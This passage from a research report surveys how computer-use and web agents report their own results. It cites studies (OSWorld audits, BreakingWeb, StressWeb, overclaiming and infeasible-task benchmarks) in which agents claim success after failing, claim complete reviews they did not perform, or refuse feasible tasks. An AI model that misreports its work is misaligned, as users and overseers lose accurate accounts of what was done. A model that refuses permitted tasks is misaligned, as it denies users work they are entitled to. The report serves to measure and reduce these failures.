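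Precision on one set of tasks is also a poor guide to precision on harder ones. If each agent succeeded on half its tasks and its likelihood ratio stayed the same, about 51% of the three-part agent's claims of success would be true, and about 64% of UI-TARS's. The ratio would probably change with the tasks, but the example shows why a precision of 80.7% on OSWorld doesn't mean that 80.7% of the agent's claims would be true elsewhere.

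### What the agent wrote before it claimed success

The failed runs often contained signs of trouble that were missing from the closing message. Kumar and colleagues searched the executor's reasoning for sixteen text patterns, including "not working", "different approach" and "going in circles", which they had fixed before running any monitoring experiments. The patterns appeared in 59 of the 71 failed runs (83%) and 131 of the 290 successful ones (45%).

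In these runs, the agent's reasoning was more informative than its claim of success. Of the 190 runs that contained such language, 69% succeeded, compared with 93% of the 171 runs without it.

Part of the difference arises because failed runs were 2.4 times as long on average, so they had more text that could match a pattern. Failed runs averaged 25.6 matching sentences and successful runs 3.5, but a few very long runs raise these averages, and the medians are 5 and 0. Adjusting for length narrows the gap, but failed runs still had 3.47 matches per ten executor calls, compared with 1.06 in successful runs. Some patterns, such as "instead of" and "alternative", also match ordinary planning, which helps explain why so many successful runs contain them.

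In some runs, the executor claimed success after noting a problem while reasoning. In one browser task, it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles," but later called "done" and scored 0. In a task on operating-system settings, it wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then called "done" and scored 0. The gate had wrongly passed seven infeasible tasks, and in four of them the executor correctly identified the problem in its reasoning but deferred to the gate. In 61 of the 64 false claims of success, the executor acknowledged no obstacle.

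Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception. The written reasoning doesn't show that the model was convinced it had failed when it wrote "done". The model may express doubt at step 20, try something else at step 25 and take the new result for success. A user would still want to know about the doubt, but the closing message almost never mentioned it.

Other failures left no such trace. In a document-editing task, the executor carried out its plan correctly, but the plan rested on wrong assumptions about the required style and would have scored 0.29. When the researchers supplied content that matched what the grader checked for, the same executor scored 0.99 in 32 steps. Its reasoning in the original run showed no sign of difficulty because it had met no problem in carrying out the plan.

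### A small browser experiment

A developer working alone found a similar pattern on websites in 2026. They gave a browser agent four short tasks and ran each one 20 times with each of two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, for 160 runs in all. The harness checked the final page against a condition the developer had set beforehand and never shown to the agent. The developer calls a false success a "silent failure".

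| Task | Silent failures, Mistral Small | Silent failures, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reach a target number of elements | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Operate controls that change | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Delete all but one element | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

In total, 91 runs were silent failures, in which the agent claimed success but had failed. Five more runs, all with Mistral Small on the deletion task, hit the step limit without a conclusion. No agent reported that it had failed. The remaining 64 runs succeeded, so 64 of 155 claims of success were true, a precision of 41%. Since 40% of all 160 runs succeeded, a run that claimed success was only about one percentage point more likely to have succeeded than any run picked at random.

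The share of success claims that were true varied widely between tasks. Every claim to have logged in was true, but only one of 40 claims was true on the task with changing controls. Neither model was consistently more reliable, since gpt-oss-120b was slightly less reliable than the other model on the counting task but much more reliable on deletion.

The agent could report failure when the problem was obvious. In a separate test, the developer ended the login session partway through by clearing the browser's cookies and reloading the page. In 18 of 20 runs, Mistral Small detected the return of the login page and reported the problem.

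In earlier runs on the same login task, a third model, Llama-3.3-70B, reported a successful login after logging itself out. The agent entered a username and password and clicked "Login". The page then showed a "Logout" link, and the agent correctly reasoned that this meant it had logged in. But instead of stopping, it clicked the link, which logged it out and brought back the "Login" link. In its closing message, the agent cited the "Login" link as evidence of a successful login. Mistral Small saw the same "Logout" link, drew the same conclusion and stopped.

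Llama-3.3-70B failed this way in 34 of 89 runs, or 38%, but the rate in individual sessions ranged from 10% to 60%. The developer then added three links at the top of the page, which moved "Logout" from first to fourth in the agent's list of elements. None of the 26 runs of this version failed silently. The change moved the harmful link away from where the agent tended to click, but it didn't teach the agent when to stop.

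This evidence is suggestive at best. One person designed the tasks, wrote the harness and analysed the results, and nobody has replicated them. The developer also found and corrected five measurement errors. The models are small or old by late-2026 standards, and the provider has withdrawn the Llama model, so the login result can't be rerun on the same service. The 41% comes from only four tasks, which is too few to conclude much about web agents in general.

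### Errors in the grading

Some claims that these audits count as false may be true, because the outcome check itself can be wrong. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld tasks have serious errors. One reviewer examined every task, a second reviewed a random sample, and Epoch AI based the estimate on how often the two agreed.

Some of the checks reject correct work, which makes a true claim of success look false. One task asks for rental cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and the check also requires pick-up and return at noon, which the instruction never mentions. In another, the stored answer to a calculation is wrong, so an agent that calculates correctly fails. Other checks are too lax and make false claims look true. In one task, the user asks the agent to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet, and the check passes any lower zoom level, even one too small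 to read.

Near misses add to the disagreement. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn in their instructions for analysing failed runs that many OSWorld checks use exact matching, so a small difference can cause complete failure. An agent may therefore claim success on a task that the benchmark marks as failed but the user would accept.

If ten percent of the 361 tasks have faulty checks, about 36 tasks are affected. If all 36 checks wrongly failed runs in which the agent truthfully claimed success, the three-part agent would have 28 false claims instead of 64, and its precision would rise to 91.5%. If all 36 wrongly passed bad results, its precision would fall to 69.8%. The true figure is probably well inside this range, because the checks err in both directions and some of the errors affect runs that the agent would have failed anyway.

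Too-strict checks account for a larger share of a strong agent's recorded failures, though, because a strong agent solves more of the tasks whose checks are sound. Kumar and colleagues themselves confirm one case in which the benchmark's scoring code crashed and the task scored 0.

Even the most generous correction for grading errors leaves the agent's claims of success nearly uninformative. If 36 failures were reclassified as successes, the agent's success rate would be 90.3% overall and 91.5% when it claimed success. Grading errors also can't explain why the executor never called "fail", because the count of those calls doesn't depend on the grader.

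### Evidence on newer models

For the newest frontier models, results on screen-based work usually include success rates and types of failure, but not how often the agent claims success. *CUAWright* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 105 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, the harder successor to OSWorld. The agent fully completed 29 tasks (27.6%), but its mean score with partial credit was 67.9%. It therefore earned an average of about 56% of the available credit on the 76 tasks it didn't complete. Outputs that looked correct but lacked precision were a leading problem, at 19.0%, and in another 10.5% the agent put the right content in the wrong place.

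An agent's closing message could easily report such failures as successes, although *CUAWright* doesn't show how often this happened. If an agent with this record claimed completion on every run, its claim precision would be 27.6%. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), which compares agents that work through screens with agents that use typed commands, describes the behaviour behind many such claims. In several runs, screen-based agents followed a plausible series of steps and declared success without checking that the exported file or saved setting existed.

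Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted false claims of success in a different kind of work, using 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents that call software tools. In the domains where only the agent could act on the system, it claimed success in 45% to 48% of failures. In a telecom domain where the simulated customer also had controls, the figure was 3%, perhaps because a customer who tries the phone can tell the agent that it still doesn't work. These are percentages of failures, so they can be compared with the share of failures that ended in a claim (90% for the three-part agent and 48% for UI-TARS), but not with either agent's claim precision.

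In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve newer models to review every file in a collection, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to report the scope of their review. They compared each report with the record of what the agent had opened. The standard was lenient, since one distinctive line from a file counted as having looked at it. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs.

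In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. In another 27.5%, it didn't mention the gap. The models differed greatly in how they misled the reader:

| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a complete review | Left the gap out | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
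| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 52% | 13% | 35% |

Grok 4.6 made few explicit false claims, but in most of its incomplete runs the reader would not have known that some files were unread. It would therefore score far better in an audit of false statements alone than in one that also counted omissions. More capable Claude and GPT models were no more honest about incomplete reviews than less capable models in the same family.

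These figures measure whether the agent did the work it reported, not whether the result was right, so they can't be converted into claim precision. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce false claims of a complete review, and they caution against applying the rates to all agent tasks. Still, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had looked at every file.

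Coding agents that make false reports have often done a good deal of real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 unfaithful claims, 69.3% of those it identified, as overstating what the work achieved. In one case, an agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code and reported "Done". However, it had uploaded the code to a new branch in the main project, and the request it was supposed to update drew on a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the request was not updated.

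## When the page says it worked and it did not

An agent verifies a task by rereading the state that the task should have changed. After submitting a return, for example, it opens the order again and looks for the return there. An agent that only reads the green confirmation banner after pressing "Submit" has not verified the return. On a working site, the banner and the order usually match, so ordinary tasks rarely show which one an agent relies on. To test this, researchers have to alter the site so that the two differ.

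### What "Saved" is evidence of

When someone presses "Save" on a web page, code in the browser sends a request to the server. The server should store the change and reply, and the browser code then displays "Saved". The message is only indirect evidence that the server stored the change, and it is wrong if the server replied without storing the change or stored only part of it.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes the same gap for agents that call software tools instead of working through a screen. It defines a call as atomic if the response accurately reflects how the call changed the state of the world. Many real calls aren't atomic. For example, a connection can time out after the server has acted, or a server can report success after applying only some of the changes.

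Verification therefore tests a condition on $S'$ and ignores $r$. For a new invoice record, the condition might be that the row exists with the right invoice number and amount. Checking only that the row exists would pass a half-written record.

Re-reading can also mislead, because a read straight after a write may come from a copy of the database that hasn't received the change yet. Mansoor and colleagues therefore allow "unknown" as the result of a check, as well as "true" or "false". If an agent submits a return, reloads the order page after one second and doesn't see it, the agent should wait and look again before submitting another.

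Their software runs the check only when the response is ambiguous, such as after a timeout. This reduced duplicate actions in their simulations. But the software accepts any response that reports success, so it would also accept a false "Saved" message.

### How BreakingWeb alters a site

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduces BreakingWeb, a benchmark that tests agents on sites that misbehave. It has 519 tasks on seven self-hosted sites: copies of Gmail, Amazon, Reddit, Robinhood and Booking, plus a course-management system and a patient portal. An agent attempts each task twice, once on the normal site and once on an altered one. The instruction, the starting task and the criterion for success stay the same, so the difference in results measures the effect of the alteration.

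The alterations act at four layers:

| Layer | When it acts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Before the page loads | Near-identical products, a phishing email |
| Server | Once, after the site's content is in place | Scrambled timestamps, a missing label |
| Network | When the browser sends a request | A temporary error, outdated data, a forged success reply |
| Client | In the page itself | A click that does nothing, a pop-up over the button |

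The layers are separate because no single mechanism can imitate every fault. *PrimBench*, the documentation of an earlier version of the benchmark, describes a client-layer fault in which the page moves a date back one day as the user submits a form. The server stores the date it received, so the page correctly confirms that the submission was saved, but with the wrong date.

Every alteration has to be detectable, meaning that an agent can still observe the true state in the page's structure, in the status code of a reply or by reading a form back. Otherwise the test would partly measure luck. Each alteration also has to be recoverable, meaning that a competent agent can work around the problem with a limited number of extra actions. If it weren't, some tasks would be impossible and reporting failure would be the right answer. Alterations must also be repeatable, resemble real faults and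 call mainly for one kind of recovery, such as waiting or verifying.

The evaluator ignores both the page and the closing message. It compares the server's data before and after the run, using this formula:

$$\text{score} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_p w_p \rho_p}{\sum_p w_p} - \sum_{n\ \text{violated}} \lambda_n\right)$$

Here $\rho_p$ is the share of required change $p$ that the agent made, $w_p$ is its weight, and $\lambda_n$ is the penalty for altering something that should have stayed the same. The clip keeps the score between 0 and 1. If the task is to mark five emails as read, an agent that marks four gets 0.8 and fails. An agent that marks all five and a sixth is penalized and also fails.

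### How much agents and people lost

Yin and colleagues tested six agents that read a text description of the page. The agents' average pass rate fell by 22.9 percentage points, from about 56% on the normal sites to 33% on the altered ones. On the altered sites, each agent failed an average of 49.4% of the tasks it had solved on the normal ones.

Some of those failures reflect ordinary variation between runs, but that variation can also turn failures into successes. Gemini-3.1-Pro lost about 30 points on tasks it had previously solved and gained only 2.5 on tasks it had previously failed. In a separate test, Opus-4.7 and Sonnet-4.6 attempted 140 of the tasks three times and lost an average of 27.1 and 27.6 points, respectively.

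The size of the drop also depends on which faults the researchers included. Three kinds of fault (near-identical decoys, forged success and outdated data) make up more than half of the catalogue. Without them, the six agents still lost 10 to 19 points each. The 22.9-point drop therefore measures how agents handle this particular collection of faults, not how often real websites cause agents to fail.

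People's pass rates fell much less than the agents' did. On 140 of the tasks, participants passed 76.4% on the normal sites and 66.4% on the altered ones at the first attempt, a drop of 10.0 points. When they repeated the same task immediately after a reset, the rates rose to 80.7% and 75.0%, which narrowed the gap to 5.7 points. The first attempt is the fairer comparison because the agents could not repeat a task with the earlier attempt in memory.

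The human figures are fairly rough. The 10.0 points amount to 14 tasks and the 5.7 points to 8. Four research collaborators made all the main recordings, and different people did the normal and altered versions of each task. This kept practice on one version from helping with the other, but it also means the drop includes differences in skill between participants, whose first-attempt pass rates on the normal sites ranged from 60% to 89%. Still, participants solved most of the altered tasks, which supports the claim that a competent user can recover from most of the faults.

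### A return that the shop never received

One task on the Amazon copy asks the agent to return an item. The altered version forges a success response, and the run by Gemini-3.1-Pro went as follows:

1. The agent submitted the return, and the browser sent the request.
2. Software at the network layer intercepted the request, so the shop's own code never received it.
3. The software sent back a forged reply with status 200, the standard code for success.
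4. The agent ended the run at its fifth step without checking the status of the order.
5. The evaluator found no return in the shop's data and scored the run 0.

The same agent had scored 1.0 on the normal site. It could have reopened the order page, seen that the return was missing and submitted it again, because the software forges a fixed number of replies and then lets requests through.

In some versions of this fault, the forged response also makes the page display a green "Saved" banner. The six text-based agents failed 70% of their 504 runs with forged success responses. The agents' failure rates ranged from 62% to 94%, with GPT-5.4-mini the highest.

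The 70% is only slightly higher than the 67% failure rate for all altered runs. It also depends partly on how hard the tasks were to begin with, so the drop in pass rate from the normal site is more informative. In one comparison, the pass rate fell by 51.5 points with silently dropped requests and by 4.8 points with decoys. Yin and colleagues caution that they didn't assign these faults to tasks at random. In a more controlled test, they varied the number of forged replies from zero to three on the same tasks. The pass rate fell steadily as the number rose for all three agents.

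The agents' prompt included an instruction to check that the task was complete before sending the closing message, but it didn't specify where to look, so an agent could easily count reading a success message as the check.

Sometimes the page itself contained evidence that the action had not succeeded. On the Robinhood copy, Gemini-3.1-Pro had to sell the worst-performing holding and buy more of the best. After two errors, the site sent forged replies that gave the order's status as "pending". The agent's closing message began, "Successfully sold all 92 shares of VTI", although no sale had gone through. Even if it couldn't complete the sale, the agent could have reported the "pending" status.

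### What counts as a failure of belief

Yin and colleagues call 75% of the text-based agents' failures "belief failures". The label applies when an agent ends a run with a completion action and at least one required change is missing, whether or not the agent claims success.

This definition can count honest reports as belief failures. A run counts, for example, if the agent ends it with the message "I submitted the return, but the order page doesn't show it". Runs that ended with the agents' separate action for reporting an impossible task don't count. But like OSWorld's FAIL, that action doesn't fit an unconfirmed result, so an honest agent would probably put its doubt in the closing message.

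Yin and colleagues don't count how many closing messages were honest. They searched the agent's final reasoning for words such as "saved", "submitted" and "completed", and found at least one in 1,134 of the 1,380 belief failures, which suggests that many of the agents thought they had succeeded. However, the search would also match "I could not confirm that the order was submitted", and it covered the reasoning before the last action, not the message to the user. Other studies suggest that the number of honest messages could be anywhere from small to substantial. Kumar and colleagues audited a desktop agent that never reported failure once it had started work, while some of the models that Smyth and colleagues tested often reported that their file reviews were incomplete.

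The 75% also leaves out 250 failed runs that fit none of the main categories. With these included, belief failures make up 66% of all 2,091 failures. The counts for each agent imply that all 250 runs came from Opus-4.7 and Sonnet-4.6. Including them lowers the belief-failure share from 61.6% to about 43% for Opus-4.7 and from 78.5% to about 49% for Sonnet-4.6. Both models were slow, so many of these runs may have hit the time limit.

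A missing change doesn't always mean the page misled the agent about its last action. In one shopping task, Opus-4.7 ordered a decoy product and described it as the highest-rated one. The shop had accepted the order, so to catch the mistake the agent had to compare the product with the instruction, not just check that an order existed. Runs with forged success responses account for only 354 of the 2,091 failures, or 17%. The 75% is therefore best read as the share of classified failures in which the agent stopped as if finished while something was missing.

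### Finished runs and each agent's base rate

Yin and colleagues also report an "FPR", or false-positive rate, for each agent. The term usually means the share of failures that a test labels as successes, but here it means the share of finished runs that failed. If every completion action were a claim of success, this figure would be 100% minus the agent's claim precision.

The figure ranges from 54% to 85% for the text-based agents, but it needs to be compared with each agent's overall success rate. The table compares the two for the altered sites and includes the pass rate on normal sites for reference. The last column is 100% minus the reported FPR, so it is rounded.

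| Agent | Normal sites, all runs | Altered sites, all runs | Altered sites, finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 46% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 15% |
| Opus-4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 45% |
| Sonnet-4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 42% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, screenshots only | 28.1% | 13.1% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4, screenshots only | 10.2% | 5.6% | 6% |
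| Opus-4.7, screenshots only | 33.7% | 15.8% | 35% |

The text-based Gemini and GPT agents took a completion action in nearly every run, so users could learn almost nothing from it about whether a run had succeeded. Opus-4.7 and Sonnet-4.6 took one in only about 65% of their runs. Opus-4.7 was much more likely to have succeeded when it did. It passed 45% of those runs, compared with 31.6% of all its runs and roughly 7% of the runs without a completion action. Yin and colleagues write that these two agents were no more accurate when they declared a run complete, which is true in comparison with the best of the other agents.

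The time limit may have ended many of the unfinished runs, so this doesn't show that Opus-4.7 was better at recognising its own failures. More than half of the finished runs failed, so a user still couldn't rely on the completion action.

### When a single click stops working

An agent can also report a false success when the page shows no success message. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 149 tasks across ten websites, comparing normal sites with six altered conditions: distorted layouts, cluttered page code, actions that randomly fail, pop-ups, and two versions of a changed click rule. Under that rule, certain controls need a double click, and a single click only selects the item. Only one version explains the rule on the page.

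The changed click rule lowered agents' performance the most. On average, agents passed 54.3% of the checkpoints within tasks on the normal sites, 31.3% when the page explained the rule and 26.2% when it didn't. Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint in all seven conditions.

Agents claimed more successes than they achieved even on the normal sites, and the gap grew under the changed click rule. At worst, they claimed 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved. True claims can't outnumber actual successes, so at that ratio at most 19% of the claims were true. DONE is a clearer claim of success here than BreakingWeb's completion actions, because the prompt told agents to use DONE when they had completed the task successfully and FAIL only when it couldn't be completed.

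Like claim precision, this ratio gets worse when the success rate falls, even if the agent claims success just as often. A worse ratio therefore shows that agents didn't reduce their claims in proportion to their successes, but it isn't enough to show that they became worse at judging their work.

Bai and colleagues' result also differs from the forged return because the evidence of failure was on the page. Their evaluator checks the state of the page instead of the server's records. After a single click, the page showed a selected item and didn't open or confirm anything. The agents needed to notice that the expected change hadn't happened, but many repeated the same action instead. About 96% of runs under the changed click rule contained consecutive identical actions, compared with 58% on the normal sites. One run had 92 identical actions in a row.

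### Text-based and screenshot-only agents

Yin and colleagues also ran three of their models using only screenshots to view the page. The text-based agents worked from a filtered accessibility tree and could click a button by giving its identifier. They also saw the page's address, their last action and any error it had caused. The screenshot-only agents received none of this.

The two groups failed differently on the altered sites:

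| Type of failure | Text-based agents | Screenshot-only agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ended the run with a required change missing | 75% | 42% |
| Got stuck or stopped without a completion action | 7% | 57% |
| Made the required changes but also an unwanted one | 18% | Less than 1% |

These are shares of the failures that fit a category. The likely explanation is that a text-based agent can nearly always operate the page, so it reaches the end of its plan and stops. A screenshot-only agent may miss a button by a few pixels, see no change and click the same place again. Repeated actions accounted for 72% of failures by the screenshot-only version of Gemini-3.1-Pro and 63% for Opus-4.7. The exception was GPT-5.4, which ended 66% of its failed screenshot-only runs with a required change missing.

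The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing text, because the two groups also used different harnesses and prompts. The rule that every alteration must be detectable is also weaker for screenshot-only agents, because a fault counts as detectable if it appears in the page's structure or a reply's status code, and these agents could see neither. But a screen view doesn't make recovery impossible, since the human participants also worked from the rendered page.

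A text-based agent mainly needs to re-read the right state before it stops. After a return, it should open the order's own page, compare the item and refund with the instruction, and wait if the record might be out of date. More time would probably not help much. Yin and colleagues reran 36 failed Opus-4.7 runs that had reached a limit, allowing 60 actions instead of 40 and up to 40 minutes. Of these, 28 failed again. They recommend re-reading but did not test an agent that always does it, so it is unknown how many failures it would prevent.

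A screenshot-only agent first has to get better at finding and operating controls. It needs the same skill to verify the result, because opening the order page also takes accurate clicks. Until then, a simple rule in the harness could help by making the agent try another route or report that it is stuck when several identical actions leave the screen unchanged.

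## Tasks that cannot be done

Yin and colleagues designed every fault in BreakingWeb so that a competent agent could work around it. By contrast, nobody could complete an infeasible task as stated, so an agent given one should stop and report that. The agent can err by continuing with an infeasible task or by refusing a feasible one, which is a false refusal. Any agent can reduce one of these errors by making more of the other, so either error rate means little on its own.

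### Five kinds of obstacle

| Kind | Example | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory instruction | "Save the table as a CSV file and keep the headings bold" (CSV files store only plain text) | The instruction and knowledge of the format |
| Missing feature | "Pay the refund in three instalments", at a shop with no such option | The shop's documentation, or a search of every menu |
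| Missing object | "Return the green jacket", when the account shows no order for one | The full order history |
| Missing permission | "Approve this refund", from an account that can only request refunds | The account's settings, or an error message |
| Missing tool | "Confirm the return in the phone app", when the agent controls only a browser | The agent's own list of actions |

Only a contradictory instruction is impossible in every environment. The other tasks would become possible if someone added the feature, created the file, granted the permission or connected the tool, so their infeasibility depends on what counts as the environment. Researchers draw that boundary in different places. *WindowsWorld* includes tasks that require an account login among its infeasible ones, although a user who has the password might prefer the agent to ask for help. Kumar and colleagues apply a stricter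 rule in the feasibility gate they put in front of their desktop agent. They acknowledge in its prompt that internet access and Python make most tasks possible, but they class a task as infeasible if only a workaround would achieve it.

### "This cannot be done" and "I could not do it"

"I could not do it" describes one attempt, whereas "this cannot be done" covers every possible attempt.

Suppose a user asks for the invoice for some running shoes. The agent opens the order page and finds a packing slip but no invoice. The shop may not issue invoices, or it may keep them under a "Documents" menu, show the link only after delivery, or send them by email on request. The order page looks the same in every case, so the agent can't tell from it whether the task is impossible or the search was too narrow.

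Bayes' rule shows how much a better search helps. Let $q$ be the probability, before searching, that the task is infeasible, and let $d$ be the probability that the agent finds the feature if it exists. If the agent finds nothing, then

$$P(\text{infeasible} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)(1-d)}$$

In Kumar and colleagues' set of 361 tasks, 27 are infeasible, so $q$ is about 0.075. If an agent finds existing features 80% of the time and declares a task impossible whenever it finds nothing, only 29% of those declarations would be right. The figure would rise to 62% if the agent found existing features 95% of the time, and to 89% if it found them 99% of the time. Repeating the same search adds little evidence, because the agent will probably miss the same place again. Checking a different source, such as the shop's help pages, adds more. It is easier to establish that a file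 is missing than that a feature is missing, because a folder listing is nearly conclusive.

Most failures happen on tasks that can be done. Only 7 of the 71 failures in Kumar and colleagues' audit were on infeasible tasks, and all seven ended in a false claim of success. The six runs that hit the step limit were therefore all on tasks that the benchmark classes as feasible. In three of them, the agent reopened the same pivot-table wizard in a spreadsheet roughly every 15 steps, while switching between the mouse, macros and scripts. The agent could truthfully have reported that it failed to build the pivot table, but it would have been wrong to report that the program could not build one.

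### How the prompt changes refusals

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-4 on WebArena with an instruction to answer "N/A" if it believed a task was impossible. GPT-4 correctly rejected 28 of the 36 impossible tasks (77.8%), but it also rejected about 426 of the 776 feasible ones (54.9%), so only about 6% of its rejections were right. Without that instruction, GPT-4 rejected only 16 of the impossible tasks (44.4%), but its success rate on the feasible ones rose from 8.6% to 13.0%.

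OSWorld's 2024 prompt discourages the agent from declaring a task impossible, the opposite of WebArena's hint. It tells the agent to return FAIL if it thinks the task can't be done, but to try its best and not return FAIL easily. How often an agent returns FAIL on OSWorld therefore reflects this warning as well as the agent's judgement.

Instructions for different parts of a system can also conflict. In Kumar and colleagues' system, the planner can attach a note to its plan if the task seems infeasible. According to the planner's prompt, the executor will then attempt the plan and confirm infeasibility if the attempt can't succeed. But the executor is instructed not to second-guess the gate, so it is supposed to disregard the planner's note.

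This conflict probably prevented some correct refusals. If the executor had reported the four infeasible tasks it recognised in its reasoning, the system would have caught 24 of the 27 instead of 20. Letting the executor report infeasible tasks might also have produced false refusals, but Kumar and colleagues didn't test this.

Clear permission to stop is not enough either. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave this permission to agents that call software tools instead of operating a screen. They told each agent to check first whether the task was feasible and, if a required tool was missing, to reply only with "STOP" and a description of what was missing. They also prohibited workarounds and answers from the model's own knowledge.

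The researchers ran three strong models on tasks from four existing test sets and recorded which tools each model used when it succeeded. To make the tasks infeasible, they then removed the tools that all the successful runs had in common, which produced 1,036 tasks. Two annotators checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible with the remaining tools. Most of the errors with an identified cause occurred because another tool could do the same job, such as a search engine in place of a dictionary.

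Nine models carried on with the infeasible tasks at average rates from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. The rate reached 99.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Larger models weren't reliably better. The largest Qwen3.5 model did better than the smallest, but the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 did worse than the 70-billion-parameter version. Extended reasoning lowered the rate by 14.6 percentage points in two mid-sized Qwen3.5 models but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% in the largest. With reasoning on, that model tended to suggest outside services the user could try instead of stopping.

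The nine models completed between 50% and 60% of the original, solvable tasks on average, but Cheng and colleagues don't report how many of the failures were false refusals. GPT-5.5's low rate of carrying on could therefore reflect better judgement, a greater readiness to stop, or both.

### Deciding before acting

Kumar and colleagues' gate is a better test because both error rates are available. Before the agent starts work, the gate checks that the files and other resources named in the instruction exist. It also looks for restrictions on method, such as "without extensions", and checks whether the program's interface offers a complete route to the result. It can run shell commands, read files, list windows and search the web for documentation.

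The gate refused 20 of the 27 infeasible tasks (74%) and none of the 334 feasible ones. Its true rate of false refusals on similar tasks is therefore probably below about 1%. The 74% is much less certain because it comes from only 27 tasks, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 87%.

Correct refusals cost an average of $0.007 each in model fees and took one step. The seven infeasible tasks that the gate missed cost an average of $0.369 each and took 31 steps, compared with $0.131 and 20 steps for a feasible task.

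The gate made no false refusals on the benchmark, but this may not hold in ordinary use. Its prompt explains the idea behind infeasibility tests and treats the need for a clever workaround as a sign that a task is infeasible. These instructions suit a benchmark that gives credit only for FAIL on such tasks. A user who just wants a photo converted may not care which program does it, and would consider the same refusal a mistake.

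The software also records a task as feasible if the gate uses up its 20 turns without reaching a verdict, which happened on 14 tasks. In one of them, the agent had to brighten an image from a presentation and succeeded, so the default was harmless. But the planner and executor received no signal that the gate had failed to decide. A third verdict, "undetermined", would have let the executor treat an obstacle as possible evidence that the task was infeasible instead of assuming that it could be done.

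The check can also make changes. The gate's instructions prohibit them, but eight of its tools can click, type, open applications and otherwise operate the desktop. In the run with the presentation, the gate left a temporary file on the desktop and an application open.

Cheng and colleagues also found that planning first made agents less likely to carry on with infeasible tasks. They split the work between a planner, which identified what the task needed, and an executor, which called the tools. With Qwen3.5-122B as planner and GPT-OSS-120B as executor, the system carried on with 2.6% of the infeasible tasks, compared with 57.8% for Qwen3.5-122B alone and 24.3% for GPT-OSS-120B alone. Changing the planner made much more difference than changing the executor.

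However, they never ran these pairs on solvable tasks. Each pair's reported combined score uses the executor's success rate working alone, so a planner that replied "STOP" to every request would score perfectly on the infeasible tasks and lose nothing on the solvable ones. The 2.6% could come from better recognition of missing tools, indiscriminate stopping, or both. Comparing the pairs on infeasible and solvable tasks would be easy, because every infeasible task in this set has a solvable original that differs only in the available tools.

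Checking feasibility before starting a task can't catch every obstacle. An early check can find missing files and tools, but a shop's website may not show that an item is excluded from returns until the customer has selected it and given a reason. The agent therefore still needs a way to report that a task is infeasible after it has started work.

### Why giving up can score well

*WindowsWorld* shows how misleading a score on infeasible tasks can be. It has 181 office tasks at four levels, and those at the fourth are infeasible because of invalid web addresses, missing files or required logins. One is to download a file from the project page of a user called "nonexistent_user_2024". The reported percentages imply only 12 such tasks, so each one is worth 8.3 percentage points.

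| Agent | One application | Several applications in sequence | Conditional tasks | Infeasible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UiPath with Gemini 3 Flash | 3.0% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Agent S3 with Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8% | 16.3% | 10.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with screenshot and accessibility tree | 35.9% | 17.5% | 14.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with numbered boxes on the screenshot | 0% | 1.3% | 0% | 25.0% |

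UiPath's agent has by far the best score on the infeasible tasks and almost the worst on everything else. It tends to judge tasks incomplete, which is correct whenever a task is impossible. UiPath and Agent S3 used the same language model and the same model for locating items on the screen, so the difference probably comes from the surrounding software, not from the language model's ability to tell which tasks are possible.

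*WindowsWorld* reports no rate of false refusals. UiPath correctly declared failure on six infeasible tasks. If it also declared failure on more than six of the 169 feasible tasks, most of its declarations were wrong. It had many chances to do so, because it failed nearly all of the feasible tasks.

The best score for a general-purpose model, GPT-5.2's 25%, is also weak evidence of good judgement. It represents three successful tasks, and in that set-up the model completed almost none of the feasible ones. The published figures also appear inconsistent, because GPT-5.2's overall score of 0.55% equals one success in 181 tasks, fewer than the three on the infeasible level alone. The grading is uncertain too, because a language model judged the runs and the researchers compared its verdicts with human ones only on feasible tasks.

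A simple calculation explains why a weak agent can benefit from giving up. Let $q$ again be the share of infeasible tasks, and let $s$ be the agent's success rate on feasible ones. If the agent always declares failure, its average score is $q$. If it always tries and never declares failure, its average score is $(1-q)s$. Giving up scores higher when

$$s < \frac{q}{1-q}$$

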